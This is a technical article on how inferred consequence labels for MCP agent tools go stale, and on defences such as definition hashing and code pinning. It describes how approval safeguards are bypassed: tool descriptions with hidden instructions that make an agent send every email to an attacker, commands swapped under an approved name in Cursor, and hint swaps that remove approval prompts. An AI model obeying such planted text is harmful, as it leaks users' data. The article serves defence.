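# Keeping inferred tool consequence labels valid as implementations and APIs change

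## What a consequence label rests on and how it goes out of date

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that read a database, edit a file, send a message or call a web service. Some of these actions are harmless and others can't be undone, so a common safeguard is to sort tools by what their calls may do. A consequence label records the worst effect a tool's calls can have: reading only, reversible writing, irreversible writing, or sending data out. The agent's software uses the label to decide whether a call may run immediately or must wait for a person's approval.

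Many tools come without a trustworthy label from their publishers, so someone else has to infer one from the tool's code, specification and documentation. An inferred label describes the tool as it was when it was analysed. The publisher may later rewrite the code, or the company behind a web service may change its rules, but the label stays the same. Whoever relies on the label can freeze what a person approved, depend on publishers to version and sign their changes, recompute the label when its inputs change, or judge each call afresh. To choose among these options, they need to know what the label depends on and how much of that the agent's software can observe.

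### How an agent gets its tools

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect language models to outside tools and data. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls it the de facto standard and lists Claude, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the products that have adopted it. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, and a client is the component in the user's application that communicates with the server. The server may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's, reached through a web address.

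Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client sends a server a tools/list request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which sets out the parameters a call may carry. It may also contain a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The application shows the definitions to the language model, which picks a tool largely based on its description. The client then sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments, which runs whatever code is attached to that name at the time. The standard fields of a definition don't include a version number for the tool or a fingerprint of its code.

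The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it leaves the design to each application. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, describes how clients usually handle approval. The client may ask for approval when a user first encounters a tool. After that, it recognises the tool by its name or identifier and typically does not fetch and check the whole definition again before each call. One-time approval is sound only if the name always refers to the same behaviour, which the protocol does not guarantee.

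Bhatt and colleagues, like others writing in 2025, describe an opening handshake between client and server in the Model Context Protocol. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, has no handshake. Each request is now self-contained, and a client may cache the tool list for a period the server suggests, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Declared hints and inferred labels

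Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four true-or-false hints about a tool's consequences. The meanings below follow the Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations*. The last column gives the value a client should assume when the author has set none.

| Hint | What "true" declares | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool creates, updates and deletes nothing in any system | false |
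| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive updates, not only additive ones | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, treating a tool with no annotations as one that may write, make destructive changes and reach the outside world. But according to a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

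A hint is also only its author's claim, and an author can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints. According to the same post, most clients trust a server once it is installed and make no finer distinctions.

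An inferred label is a conclusion that someone other than the tool's author has drawn from evidence, whereas a declared hint comes from the author. Their categories also differ. The protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive", but an approval rule usually depends on whether anyone can undo the effect. For example, changing a support ticket's title overwrites the old one, so it isn't additive, but a colleague can change it back. Similarly, openWorldHint doesn't single out tools that send data out, because it also covers a search that mostly brings text in.

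A hint is part of the tool's definition, so a client that fetches the tool list again gets the latest claim from the tool's author, whether or not it is correct. But fetching the list does not update an inferred label, because that label is stored by whoever computed it.

### The five inputs

What a call can do depends on five things.

1. The tool definition fixes which arguments a caller may supply and tells the model what the tool is for.
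2. The server's code turns those arguments into actions.
3. The code's dependencies, meaning the libraries it uses and the further libraries that those use in turn, carry out much of the work.
4. The remote service that the tool calls decides what a request finally does to the data.
5. The configuration and credentials determine which settings apply and which data the tool may touch.

Documentation is evidence about these inputs, not one of them, and it is often the only evidence an analyst has about a remote service whose code is private. It can be out of date, so a label inferred from it may be wrong from the start.

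Different parties also control the inputs. The server's publisher controls the definition and the code, other maintainers control the libraries, a company runs the remote service, and an administrator at the user's organisation usually issues the credential. Any of them can change the tool's effects without consulting the others, and perhaps without knowing that the tool exists.

A label is valid if it does not understate the worst effect any possible call could have, and a valid label is exact if it does not overstate that effect either. A possible call can use any argument the server accepts and reach any data the credential can access, so one rare option can move a tool into a worse class. Read-only is the mildest class, followed by reversible write. Irreversible writes and sending data out both rank above these because neither can be undone, and a tool that does both needs both labels.

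A stale label was right when it was assigned but is no longer valid or no longer exact. If a publisher removes the delete function from a tool labelled "irreversible write", the label is still valid but no longer exact, and people keep approving calls that no longer need approval. A label that is no longer valid is more serious, because a dangerous call can run without anyone being asked to approve it.

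Even an exact consequence label covers only what one tool does, so an approval rule has to handle combinations of tools separately. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog post, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has.

### One label and five changes

Consider an invented tool, archive_ticket, which a company's support agent uses to tidy its helpdesk. The server sends this definition:

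```json
{
  "name": "archive_ticket",
  "description": "Archive a support ticket. Staff can restore it later.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["ticket_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

The server code behind the tool calls a function named remove in a library for the helpdesk service. That function has a setting, permanent, which is off by default. When it is off, the service moves the ticket to an archive and keeps it there indefinitely. The code also contains an unfinished branch for permanent deletion, which no call can reach because the server rejects any argument that the schema does not list. The credential allows archiving, restoring and deleting, but only in the support queue. An analyst reads all this and labels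 the tool "reversible write". Under the company's rules, reversible writes run without approval, while irreversible writes and anything that sends data out need a person's approval.

Now change one input at a time, putting everything else back as it was.

**The definition gains a purge option.** The publisher finishes testing the deletion branch and adds an optional parameter, purge, to the schema. The model can now permanently delete a ticket. Most calls will still only archive, but the worst possible call is now an irreversible write, so the label is no longer valid. The destructiveHint annotation is also wrong unless the publisher updates it.

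A new release of the server emails the customer whenever a ticket is archived. Staff can still restore the ticket, but they can't recall the email, which discloses the ticket's subject line outside the company. The label "reversible write" is still true of the ticket, but it understates what the call does because it doesn't cover the email.

**A library's default switches to hard deletion.** The library's maintainers turn on the `permanent` option by default in `remove`, so that the function's behavior matches its name. The server's own code is unchanged, but once it runs with the new library, every ordinary call permanently deletes a ticket. The server's publisher may not know about the change.

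**The service starts erasing archived tickets after 30 days.** The request and its immediate result do not change, and the label looks right for a month. After that, nobody can restore the ticket. Because the label has to cover the worst effect, it should now be "irreversible write" or include a time limit, which the simple classes do not support. The new rule may also apply to tickets that the agent archived weeks ago, when the label was still valid.

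**An administrator widens the credential** to cover all queues instead of only the support queue. One of those queues holds privacy requests, and the company had already set the service to erase any ticket there as soon as someone archives it. The tool can now erase tickets irreversibly, although no software has changed. Credentials can also keep a label valid. If the original credential had not included the right to delete, the service would have refused both the purge option and the library's new default.

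Only the purge option appears in anything the server must send to the client. How much more the client could observe depends on where the server runs.

| Change | In the tools/list response | In the installed files, if the server runs locally | Where else a trace may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge option added | Yes | Yes | The server's release notes |
| Email to the customer | No | Yes | The server's release notes |
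| Library deletes by default | No | Yes, if the check covers libraries | The library's release notes |
| Erasure after 30 days | No | No | The service's retention policy |
| Wider credential | No | No | The service's permission settings |

If the server runs on somebody else's machine, the third column is empty, four of the five changes leave the tool's name and definition the same, and the client receives no notice of them.

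The protocol specification lets a server vary its tool list with the caller's credentials, so a caller with wider access may see new tools, but the entry for archive_ticket would look the same. The specification also recommends that the description of a tool that creates lasting state, such as a shopping basket, give the retention period. If a publisher did the same for archived tickets, the 30-day rule would show up as a change in the description, provided the publisher knew about the rule.

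Even the purge option may not reach clients immediately. The sample response in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) marks a tool list as fresh for five minutes, during which a client may keep using its old copy. A server can announce a change sooner to clients that have asked for such notices. But a client that approved archive_ticket by name and never compares the new definition with the old will miss the purge option even if the new list arrives promptly.

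### Maintenance and rug pulls

All five changes could come from ordinary maintenance, which can make labels stale without anyone intending harm. The people who make these changes usually have no reason to hide them. A publisher can also make the same kinds of change in bad faith, after winning approval for a harmless version of the tool.

The security company Invariant Labs named the MCP version of this attack. Its *MCP Security Notification* (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, 1 April 2025) describes an "MCP rug pull" as a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. In *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit of attacks on MCP, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit the company with proposing the attack first. By 9 April, the programmer Willison (2025) was quoting another writer's account of tools that redefine themselves after installation.

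Invariant Labs focused on the tool description because the model tends to follow instructions in it. In one of the company's experiments with Cursor, the description of a tool for adding numbers contained hidden instructions about a different, trusted tool for sending email, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker. A rewritten description can therefore cause harm through another tool even while the label on its own tool remains accurate.

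Bhatt and colleagues use "rug pull" more widely, for any malicious change by the provider to an approved tool's functionality, data access or permission requirements. In their example, a "Daily Wallpaper" tool begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, while still presenting itself as version 1.0 so that no new approval prompt appears. This wider sense suits consequence labels better, because a change to the code can invalidate a label just as a change to the description can. Sabotage of a library is a related case. Shen and colleagues list dependency manipulation alongside rug pulls, and the server's publisher may be one of its victims.

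Motive makes no difference to the label, because the ticket is erased whether a careless maintainer or an attacker changed the default. Motive does affect detection, because an honest maintainer will often raise the version number and write a release note, while an attacker has a strong incentive to leave the name, version and hints unchanged.

A hash, or digest, is one of two devices for recognising change that come up in nearly every proposed remedy. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data, even a single comma, produces a different one. A client that stored the hash of a definition at approval can later use it to tell that the definition has changed, but not whether the change matters.

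Semantic versioning is a convention for labeling releases with three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first number rises when a release breaks compatibility, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. The publisher chooses the number, so the library that began deleting tickets by default might go from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0, or to 2.4.2 if its maintainers considered the old default a bug.

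## Freezing the tool definition with a hash

A person who approves a tool agrees only to the name, description and parameters that the application displayed. People who favour freezing conclude that if the server later sends a different definition, the client should treat it as an unapproved tool and block it until somebody has read the new version. Hashing makes this rule easy to apply, because the client compares two short hashes at each fetch and needs a person only when they differ.

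The rule also blocks a tool from running under an inferred label if its definition has changed since the analyst read it and assigned the label.

### The case for blocking every change

*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (July 2025), an announcement from the security company Trail of Bits, sets out the argument at length and describes mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that relays every message between the application and a server. When someone installs a new server, the wrapper blocks all of its tools and hides their descriptions from the application. The user reads the descriptions, parameters and server instructions at a command line and confirms that they trust the server. If the publisher later adds a tool, or changes a tool's description or parameters, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it.

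The wrapper withholds the text as well as the call because a language model reads tool descriptions before it calls anything. In an attack that Trail of Bits calls "line jumping", instructions hidden in a description steer the model as soon as it reads them. A confirmation prompt before each call comes too late, because the attack can succeed without the model calling any of the malicious server's tools. Any edited field can carry new instructions, so Trail of Bits treats every edit as suspect.

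The alternatives to hashing have drawbacks. A scanner that inspects a server at installation won't see changes in later updates, and Trail of Bits points out that server registries have no common procedure for reviewing code. ETDI, proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, relies on signatures, so publishers and application developers would both have to change their software, and someone would have to manage the keys. A client can hash the tool definitions it receives without anyone's help, even against the publisher's wishes.

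Comparing hashes also requires no judgement about content, so the result doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, the developer jkelly-dev1 gave two models a tool whose schema had gained a parameter with an outside web address as its default. Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six but never filled in the new parameter. A client that had stored a hash of the old schema would have blocked the tool for both models.

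Several other programs work on the same principle. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a proxy that hides a changed tool from the agent's search and returns an error if the agent calls it anyway. The command-line program mcpseal (version 0.1.4, August 2026) writes the hashes to a file that a team can keep alongside its code. Using a test client and three server libraries, Rashidi (2026) found that nothing in the protocol forces a client to ask again after a definition changes (*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*).

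### From definition to stored digest

The programs differ in detail, but the procedure has six steps.

1. The client sends a tools/list request and receives the definitions.
2. It rewrites each definition in canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing the same data.
3. It computes a hash of that text, usually with the SHA-256 function, whose digests all have the same length however long the text is.
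4. When a person approves the tool, the client stores the digest under the server's identity and the tool's name.
5. At every later fetch, the client repeats the first three steps and compares the new digest with the stored one.
6. If they match, the tool stays available. If they differ, the client withholds the definition from the model, refuses calls to the tool and asks a person to review it. Approval replaces the stored digest.

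A client should also keep the approved definition, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. MCPProxy stores the previous and current descriptions and schemas, so a reviewer can see what changed.

The server's identity in step 4 has to come from a source the server can't control. In one of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server reported the first one's name and offered an identical definition. A client that stored approvals under the reported name accepted the second server, but a client that stored them under the command used to start the server did not. Trail of Bits' wrapper, *mcp-context-protector*, identifies a server by its launch command or web address, according to its documentation. Even a trivial change to the command makes it a new server that needs approval from scratch.

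How soon step 5 catches a change depends on how often the client fetches the tool definitions. According to the documentation, the wrapper checks them when it connects and when the server announces that its tools have changed. But the Model Context Protocol only recommends that servers send these announcements, and an attacker has good reason not to send them. mcpseal rechecks a server's definitions each time they pass through it.

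Caching can further delay detection of a changed tool. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that set a five-minute cache on its tool list and changed a tool after approval. A client that kept the list for the full five minutes would have made nine calls to the changed tool before it fetched the list again and blocked the rest. Fetching the list at least once a minute reduced those calls to one. Fetching it before every call reduced them to zero, but required twelve list requests, compared with two under the five-minute cache.

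### Why the text needs a canonical form

Servers send tool definitions as JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields. The format allows many ways of writing the same data. Here are two shortened definitions:

```json
{"name": "archive_ticket", "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "required": ["ticket_id"]}}
```

```json
{
  "inputSchema": { "required": ["ticket_id"], "type": "object" },
  "name": "archive_ticket"
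}
```

Both describe the same tool, but the fields come in a different order and the spacing differs. A hash function works on the characters, so it gives two different digests. A server might switch from one form to the other simply because its publisher upgraded a JSON library, and the client would then block a tool that hadn't changed. Canonical form turns both texts into this one before hashing:

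```json
{"inputSchema":{"required":["ticket_id"],"type":"object"},"name":"archive_ticket"}
```

*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form. The scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts field names at every level of nesting, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5, for example. It encodes the result as UTF-8, the most common way of storing text as bytes. The RFC series includes the internet's technical standards, but RFC 8785 is an informational document, not a standard.

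The scheme preserves list order because order often matters. The order of required parameters doesn't, so a publisher who swaps two of them triggers a false alarm. The Trail of Bits wrapper avoids this by ignoring the order of tools and parameters.

RFC 8785 also leaves the wording of text fields unchanged. Some programs normalize the text, for instance by collapsing repeated spaces and deleting invisible characters. jkelly-dev1 found that sorting fields did not reduce detection, whereas normalizing the text removed one false alarm but missed one harmful change. An attacker can use invisible characters to make the description a person sees differ from the one a model receives, so a client that deletes them before hashing removes evidence of the attack.

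Programs that only compare their own digests don't need to follow RFC 8785 exactly. In the source code hosted by the server directory Glama, mcp-context-protector sorts the fields and removes the spaces with Python's ordinary JSON function. By default, that function writes an accented letter as an escape code, while RFC 8785 keeps the letter, so the two methods would produce different digests for a description containing "café". This matters only when separate programs have to agree, as they would if publishers issued digests for their tools.

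### Which fields the hash covers

A hash detects changes only in the fields it includes. For each field, the table shows what changes a hash can miss by omitting it and which of four programs include it. The fourth program is a software library. ai-tool-guard's *MCP* module hashes only a tool's name and schema.

| Field | A change that escapes if the hash omits it | Programs that hash it |
|---|---|---|
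| Name | One tool takes over another's name, if the client looks up approvals by digest alone | All four |
| Title | The name displayed to the user changes from "Delete ticket" to "Tidy ticket" | None |
| Description | The text gains hidden instructions, or loses the promise that staff can restore a ticket | mcp-context-protector, MCPProxy, mcpseal |
| Input schema | The tool gains a purge parameter, or an existing parameter gets a new default | All four, but mcp-context-protector only in part |
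| Output schema | The declared results expand to include the customer's address | mcp-context-protector |
| Annotations | A tool marked destructive becomes read-only | None |
| Server instructions | New text directs the model to archive every ticket it reads | mcp-context-protector |

None of the four programs includes annotations in its digest, which is a serious gap when the client uses them to decide whether to ask for approval. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles them. It always requires approval for a tool whose destructiveHint is true. If readOnlyHint is true instead, it may approve the tool automatically, depending on the user's settings. A publisher could therefore switch the two hints and remove the prompt without changing any of the four digests. A client that relies on its own inferred label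 would still show the prompt, but it would miss an easily checked sign that the tool may have changed.

The digest covers only part of the input schema because mcp-context-protector leaves out rules that apply to the schema as a whole. In the code that Glama hosts, the program builds a new record with only selected details of each parameter, such as its type, default and permitted values. One rule it omits from the archive_ticket definition is additionalProperties, which is set to false and makes the server reject any argument that the schema doesn't list. If the publisher changed it to true, a call could reach the unfinished deletion branch, and the digest would stay the same.

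Hashing the whole definition as it arrived is safer than hashing selected fields. jkelly-dev1 tested different selections of fields on eight harmful changes. Hashing only the name and description missed most of them, while hashing everything caught all but one. The missed change involved a definition that referred to a schema in a separate online document, which somebody could edit without changing the definition itself. jkelly-dev1 devised all eight changes, so the test shows which kinds can escape detection but doesn't measure how common they are.

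If the approval screen shows only a name and a description, the user hasn't knowingly agreed to the annotations or the output schema, so consent is a weaker reason to hash those fields and block changes to them. The argument is stronger if the application shows the full definition at first approval and every difference afterwards.

### One hash per tool or one per server

A client can store a digest for each tool or a single digest for everything a server sends. With a single digest, any addition, edit or removal blocks the whole server. mcp-shield likewise makes a server's first approval all-or-nothing. The tool list stays empty and every call fails until someone approves the manifest, which is mcp-shield's record of the server.

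A single digest covering all of a server's tools is simple, but correcting a spelling mistake in one description disables every other tool on the server. The digest also depends on receiving a consistent list. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification helps by encouraging servers to return tools in the same order each time, and its *Key Changes* (2026) states that the list no longer varies between connections.

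Hashing each tool separately limits the disruption. The tests for mcp-context-protector, as Glama hosts them, specify what should happen in each case:

- If the publisher adds a tool, the wrapper blocks only the new tool.
- If the publisher changes a tool, the wrapper blocks only that tool.
- If the publisher removes a tool, it disappears and the user doesn't have to approve anything.
- If the publisher changes the server's instructions, the wrapper blocks the whole server, because the instructions can affect how the model uses any of its tools.

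Letting a tool disappear without approval can be harmful, even though the agent can now do less. Suppose the server also had a restore_ticket tool, and staff had no other way to bring a ticket back. Removing it would make archiving irreversible, while the definition and digest of archive_ticket stayed the same. Detecting this would require a check that covers the server's tools together.

The wrapper's code keeps earlier approvals when it saves a server's new configuration. A tool that is removed and later returns with its old definition can therefore run without a new prompt, even if the publisher changed the tool's code in the meantime.

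### Trust on first use

All these programs rely on trust on first use, which means they accept the first version of a definition that a person approves and compare later versions with it. They have nothing to compare the first version with, so if the publisher hid instructions in it and the reviewer missed them, the client will keep accepting them. A mistaken inferred label also survives, because a matching digest shows only that the definition hasn't changed since the analyst mislabeled it.

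The protection therefore depends largely on how carefully someone reads the first version. Trail of Bits requires a manual review before any tool works, and the reviewer can use a separate program to look for malicious instructions. MCPProxy automatically approves all of a server's current tools once the user trusts the server, on the reasoning that trusting a server means trusting the tools it comes with. It blocks only later changes, so the user may never have read the definitions that later versions have to match.

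A user who moves to a new computer or deletes the stored approvals also goes through first use again, and whatever definition the server is sending at that time becomes the new reference. If an attacker has taken over the server by then, that reference is the altered definition. A team that shares its mcpseal file avoids some of these repeats, because a new colleague's client compares the server's definition with the version the team approved earlier.

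### Approval by name: the Cursor flaw

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, reported a flaw in how the code editor Cursor handled approvals. They were writing for Check Point Research, a security research group. Cursor reads a configuration file in each project's folder, where every entry has a name and a command that starts an MCP server on the user's machine. Cursor asked for approval the first time it met an entry. After that, it recognised the entry only by its name and did not check whether the command was still the one the user had approved.

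Anyone who could edit the file could therefore wait for approval and then put a different command under the same name. Cursor would run the new command without asking, and again whenever the user reopened the project. Teams often share these files through a code repository, so anyone who could edit the repository could run programs on a colleague's computer. In their demonstration, Charikov and colleagues replaced a harmless command with one that gave them remote access to the machine.

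Cursor acknowledged in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker could achieve "remote and persistent code execution" by modifying a configuration file the user already trusted. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025).

The GCVE (2025) copy of the record lists version 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. It gives two severity scores out of 10: 7.2 from the body that issued the record and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The first is lower because it was calculated for an attacker who needs extensive permissions rather than limited ones. A US government assessment of 4 August 2025 recorded no exploitation.

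Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry now triggers a prompt, even an added space. A canonical form would prevent some needless prompts, but allowing them seems reasonable for a short file that people edit by hand.

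LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also ties approval to content in its coding agent. The agent stores a fingerprint of the server's configuration with each saved approval. It reads approvals only from the user's own settings, so a file in a shared repository can't approve itself.

Cursor's file contained the command that starts a server, not the tool definitions the server sends. A client should check both, since a new command can start a different program that sends identical definitions. Even an unchanged command may run different code, because it usually names a file that someone can edit without renaming.

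### What a matching digest leaves open

A hash of the definition detects only one of the five changes to archive_ticket, the new purge option. The other four don't change the definition the user approved, so the hashes match, the client gives no warning, and calls still run without approval under the label "reversible write".

Even when the hash catches a change, the client can only refuse the tool, because it can't make a remote server run the old version. The company then has to accept the purge option or stop archiving tickets through the agent.

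## Freezing the code behind the tool

A label inferred from a server's code holds only for that code. The stronger form of the freezing view is therefore that users should pin the code too, so that the program they run is the one the analyst read.

Pinning code also lets a user who runs the server locally keep using the earlier version of a tool while somebody analyses the new release. With a hashed definition, the client can only block the tool when the definition changes. However, pinning also delays security fixes until someone updates the pin.

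Under this approach, a label belongs to a particular set of files. A client could store it in a record like this one, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "tool": "archive_ticket",
  "label": "reversible write",
  "definition": "sha256:41c0...",
  "code": "sha256:9b7e..."
}
```

If either hash no longer matches, the client stops relying on the label and asks for approval before each call until someone has analysed the new version. The level of protection depends on which files the second hash covers.

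### Launch commands without a version

In a client's configuration file, the entry that starts the invented helpdesk server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "helpdesk": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "helpdesk-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

The program npx fetches a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and runs it. This entry gives the package's name but no version. Archestra's *npx MCP server install is not installation* explains that npx then downloads and caches the release that the publisher has marked as the latest. The -y flag skips the confirmation prompt. The publisher can therefore replace the code between one start of the server and the next. Cursor's corrected approval check wouldn't catch this, because it looks for changes to the entry and the entry hasn't changed.

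New releases don't always reach users immediately. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues point out in *Scanning the Harness* (2026) that npm can also run a copy that is already installed or cached. Two people who share a configuration file may therefore run different releases, depending on when each first used the command. An analyst who reads the newest release may be reading code that neither person runs.

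Kapner and colleagues also scanned public GitHub repositories that contain configuration for AI coding agents and found 1,063 agent setups with MCP configuration. Of these, 260 (24.5%) had at least one entry that named a package without a version. Before the team excluded test files, templates and packages local to the project, the scanner had found 961 such entries in 272 repositories, an average of about 3.5 per repository.

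The other three quarters didn't necessarily pin their servers, because a setup that only connects to remote servers has no package version to pin. The study also didn't measure whether anyone had pinned the versions of the libraries that servers use. Its sample favours repositories that advertise agent tooling, so private company configurations may differ. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gathered a larger collection of 9,200 server entries with their launch commands, which could give a second figure, but it lists the frequency of version pinning as a question for future research.

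### What each kind of pin fixes

A user can pin code at several levels, and each leaves something free to change.

| What the user records | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact package version | The server's own published files | The libraries, within the ranges the server accepts |
| Lock file with hashes | The server's package and all its libraries, including transitive dependencies | The program that runs the code, such as Node.js, and the operating system |
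| Source commit | Every file in the publisher's repository | The libraries, unless the repository has a lock file and the installation follows it |
| Container image digest | The server, its libraries and the system files packed with them | Settings and files that the user supplies when the container starts |

**Exact version.** Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows how to specify a version in common launch programs. The user adds it after an @ sign with npx, as in helpdesk-mcp@1.2.3, or after a double equals sign with uvx, which runs Python packages. npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number for different files, so the number reliably identifies the same files as long as the registry is sound.

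The version number fixes only the server's own package. That package lists the libraries it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. The helpdesk server might list its library as ^2.4.1, which npm interprets as any release from 2.4.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. If the library's maintainers release the switch to permanent deletion as version 2.4.2, npm can choose that release the next time it installs helpdesk-mcp@1.2.3 from scratch. The label would then be invalid even though the user has pinned the server. The range would have excluded the release if the maintainers had numbered it 3.0.0.

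The publisher may well have tested the server with fixed library versions, but users won't necessarily get the same versions by default. npm ignores the ordinary lock file, package-lock.json, when it installs a published package. Publishers can instead include npm-shrinkwrap.json, which npm does follow.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pinned the versions of 16 published MCP servers and repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses, three of them after a reinstall at the same versions. A reinstall can bring in newer libraries, but a remote service could also have changed in the meantime. A different response doesn't necessarily mean a different consequence, and a side effect such as a hidden email may never appear in a response. The study shows that a tool's behaviour can change while its server's version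 is pinned, but it doesn't measure how often labels become stale.

A lock file records the exact version and integrity hash of every package in an installation. If npm downloads a package whose hash differs from the recorded one, it stops the installation. To protect an MCP server this way, a company can install the server in its own folder, keep the resulting `package-lock.json`, and install every further copy with `npm ci`, which follows the lock file exactly. The launch command must then start the installed copy instead of using `npx` to find the package again.

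A lock file lists packages but doesn't preserve them. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in JavaScript packages, needed old releases to reproduce known flaws, but for 37 published advisories, npm no longer offered the vulnerable version. The benchmark therefore keeps copies of its packages and all their transitive dependencies in a private registry. A company that wants to keep running an old server needs a similar store, or it may be unable to install the approved code on a new computer.

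Pinning a label to a source commit suits an analyst who works from source, because the label then refers to exactly the files the analyst read. A commit is a saved state of a code repository, and the version-control program Git identifies it by a hash that depends on every file it contains. A publisher can't change the code behind that hash, but can move a branch such as "main", or even a release tag such as "v1.2.3", to different code. Pinning the commit protects the user only if the user builds the server from that commit. A package on npm may have the same name and version as the source on GitHub but contain different code, because npm doesn't generally require the two to match.

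**Image digest.** A container image packs a server with its libraries and the system files it needs. Programs such as Docker run the image in partial isolation from the rest of the machine. An image's tag, such as "latest" or "1.2.3", can be moved to a different image, much as a Git tag can be moved to a different commit. Its digest is computed from its contents, so an image launched by digest always starts from the same files. Of these pins, the digest fixes the most code with a single value. The analyst still has to inspect the image, because the source code alone doesn't show which library versions the publisher packed into it.

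Each of these pins can fail if the program downloads code when it runs. A server might fetch a plug-in from a web address at start-up, and whoever controls that address can replace the plug-in while the package, lock file and image stay the same. An image's start command can even be an unversioned npx command, so the server it runs can change while the digest stays the same. Some packages also use installation scripts to download a browser or a compiled program, and the lock file has no hash for that download.

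An analyst therefore has to check whether the tool's code fetches other code, and shouldn't treat the label as pinned if it does. The user can reduce the risk by letting the container connect only to the helpdesk service.

### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, an update to one MCP server caused the kind of change that a definition hash cannot detect. The developers of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email such as receipts and password resets, had put an MCP server with four tools on GitHub. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists them. One sends email, one sends email using a template, one lists the templates, and one reports delivery statistics. Another developer copied this code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

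The security company Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code, line 231, that blind-copied the developer on every email the server sent.

Postmark said it had no part in the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Its own email service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first harmful version.

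The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the developer, but it reached these numbers by guessing that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If those dates are right, the harmless versions were available for only about two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account that teams had come to trust the tool in their daily work.

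Koi's account doesn't discuss the tool definitions, but it states that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16. A server can add a blind copy in its own code without a new parameter or description, so the definitions, and any hash of them, were very probably unchanged.

A fresh consequence label might not have helped either. An email-sending tool already belongs in the classes "irreversible write" and "sends data out", and the extra recipient added in version 1.0.16 was a new consequence within those classes. A careful company would have asked a person to approve each email, but that person would have seen only the intended recipient and agreed. Keeping the old code would have prevented the harm, even though the label was still valid.

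Several kinds of pin would have done that:

- An exact version of 1.0.15 or earlier would have kept out the new release. A range such as ^1.0.15 would have accepted it, because only the third number rose.
- A lock file made before 17 September would have had the same effect, as would the digest of an image built with an earlier version.
- A commit in Postmark's own repository would have avoided the copied package altogether. Semgrep makes a similar point, that using the genuine server from GitHub would have been enough.

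Pinning a version too late would have preserved the backdoor. Someone who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept running the backdoored code until they learned of the problem. After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. This did not remove copies already installed, and it stopped users who had pinned 1.0.15 from installing that version from npm.

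A server needs a pin even when it comes from its real publisher. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed as malicious releases 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of an MCP server from Postman, a company that makes software for developing APIs. The package was published under Postman's name on npm, and the record cites reports on Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack that compromised packages from many genuine publishers. Users who had pinned an earlier release would not have received these versions automatically.

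### Servers that run on someone else's machine

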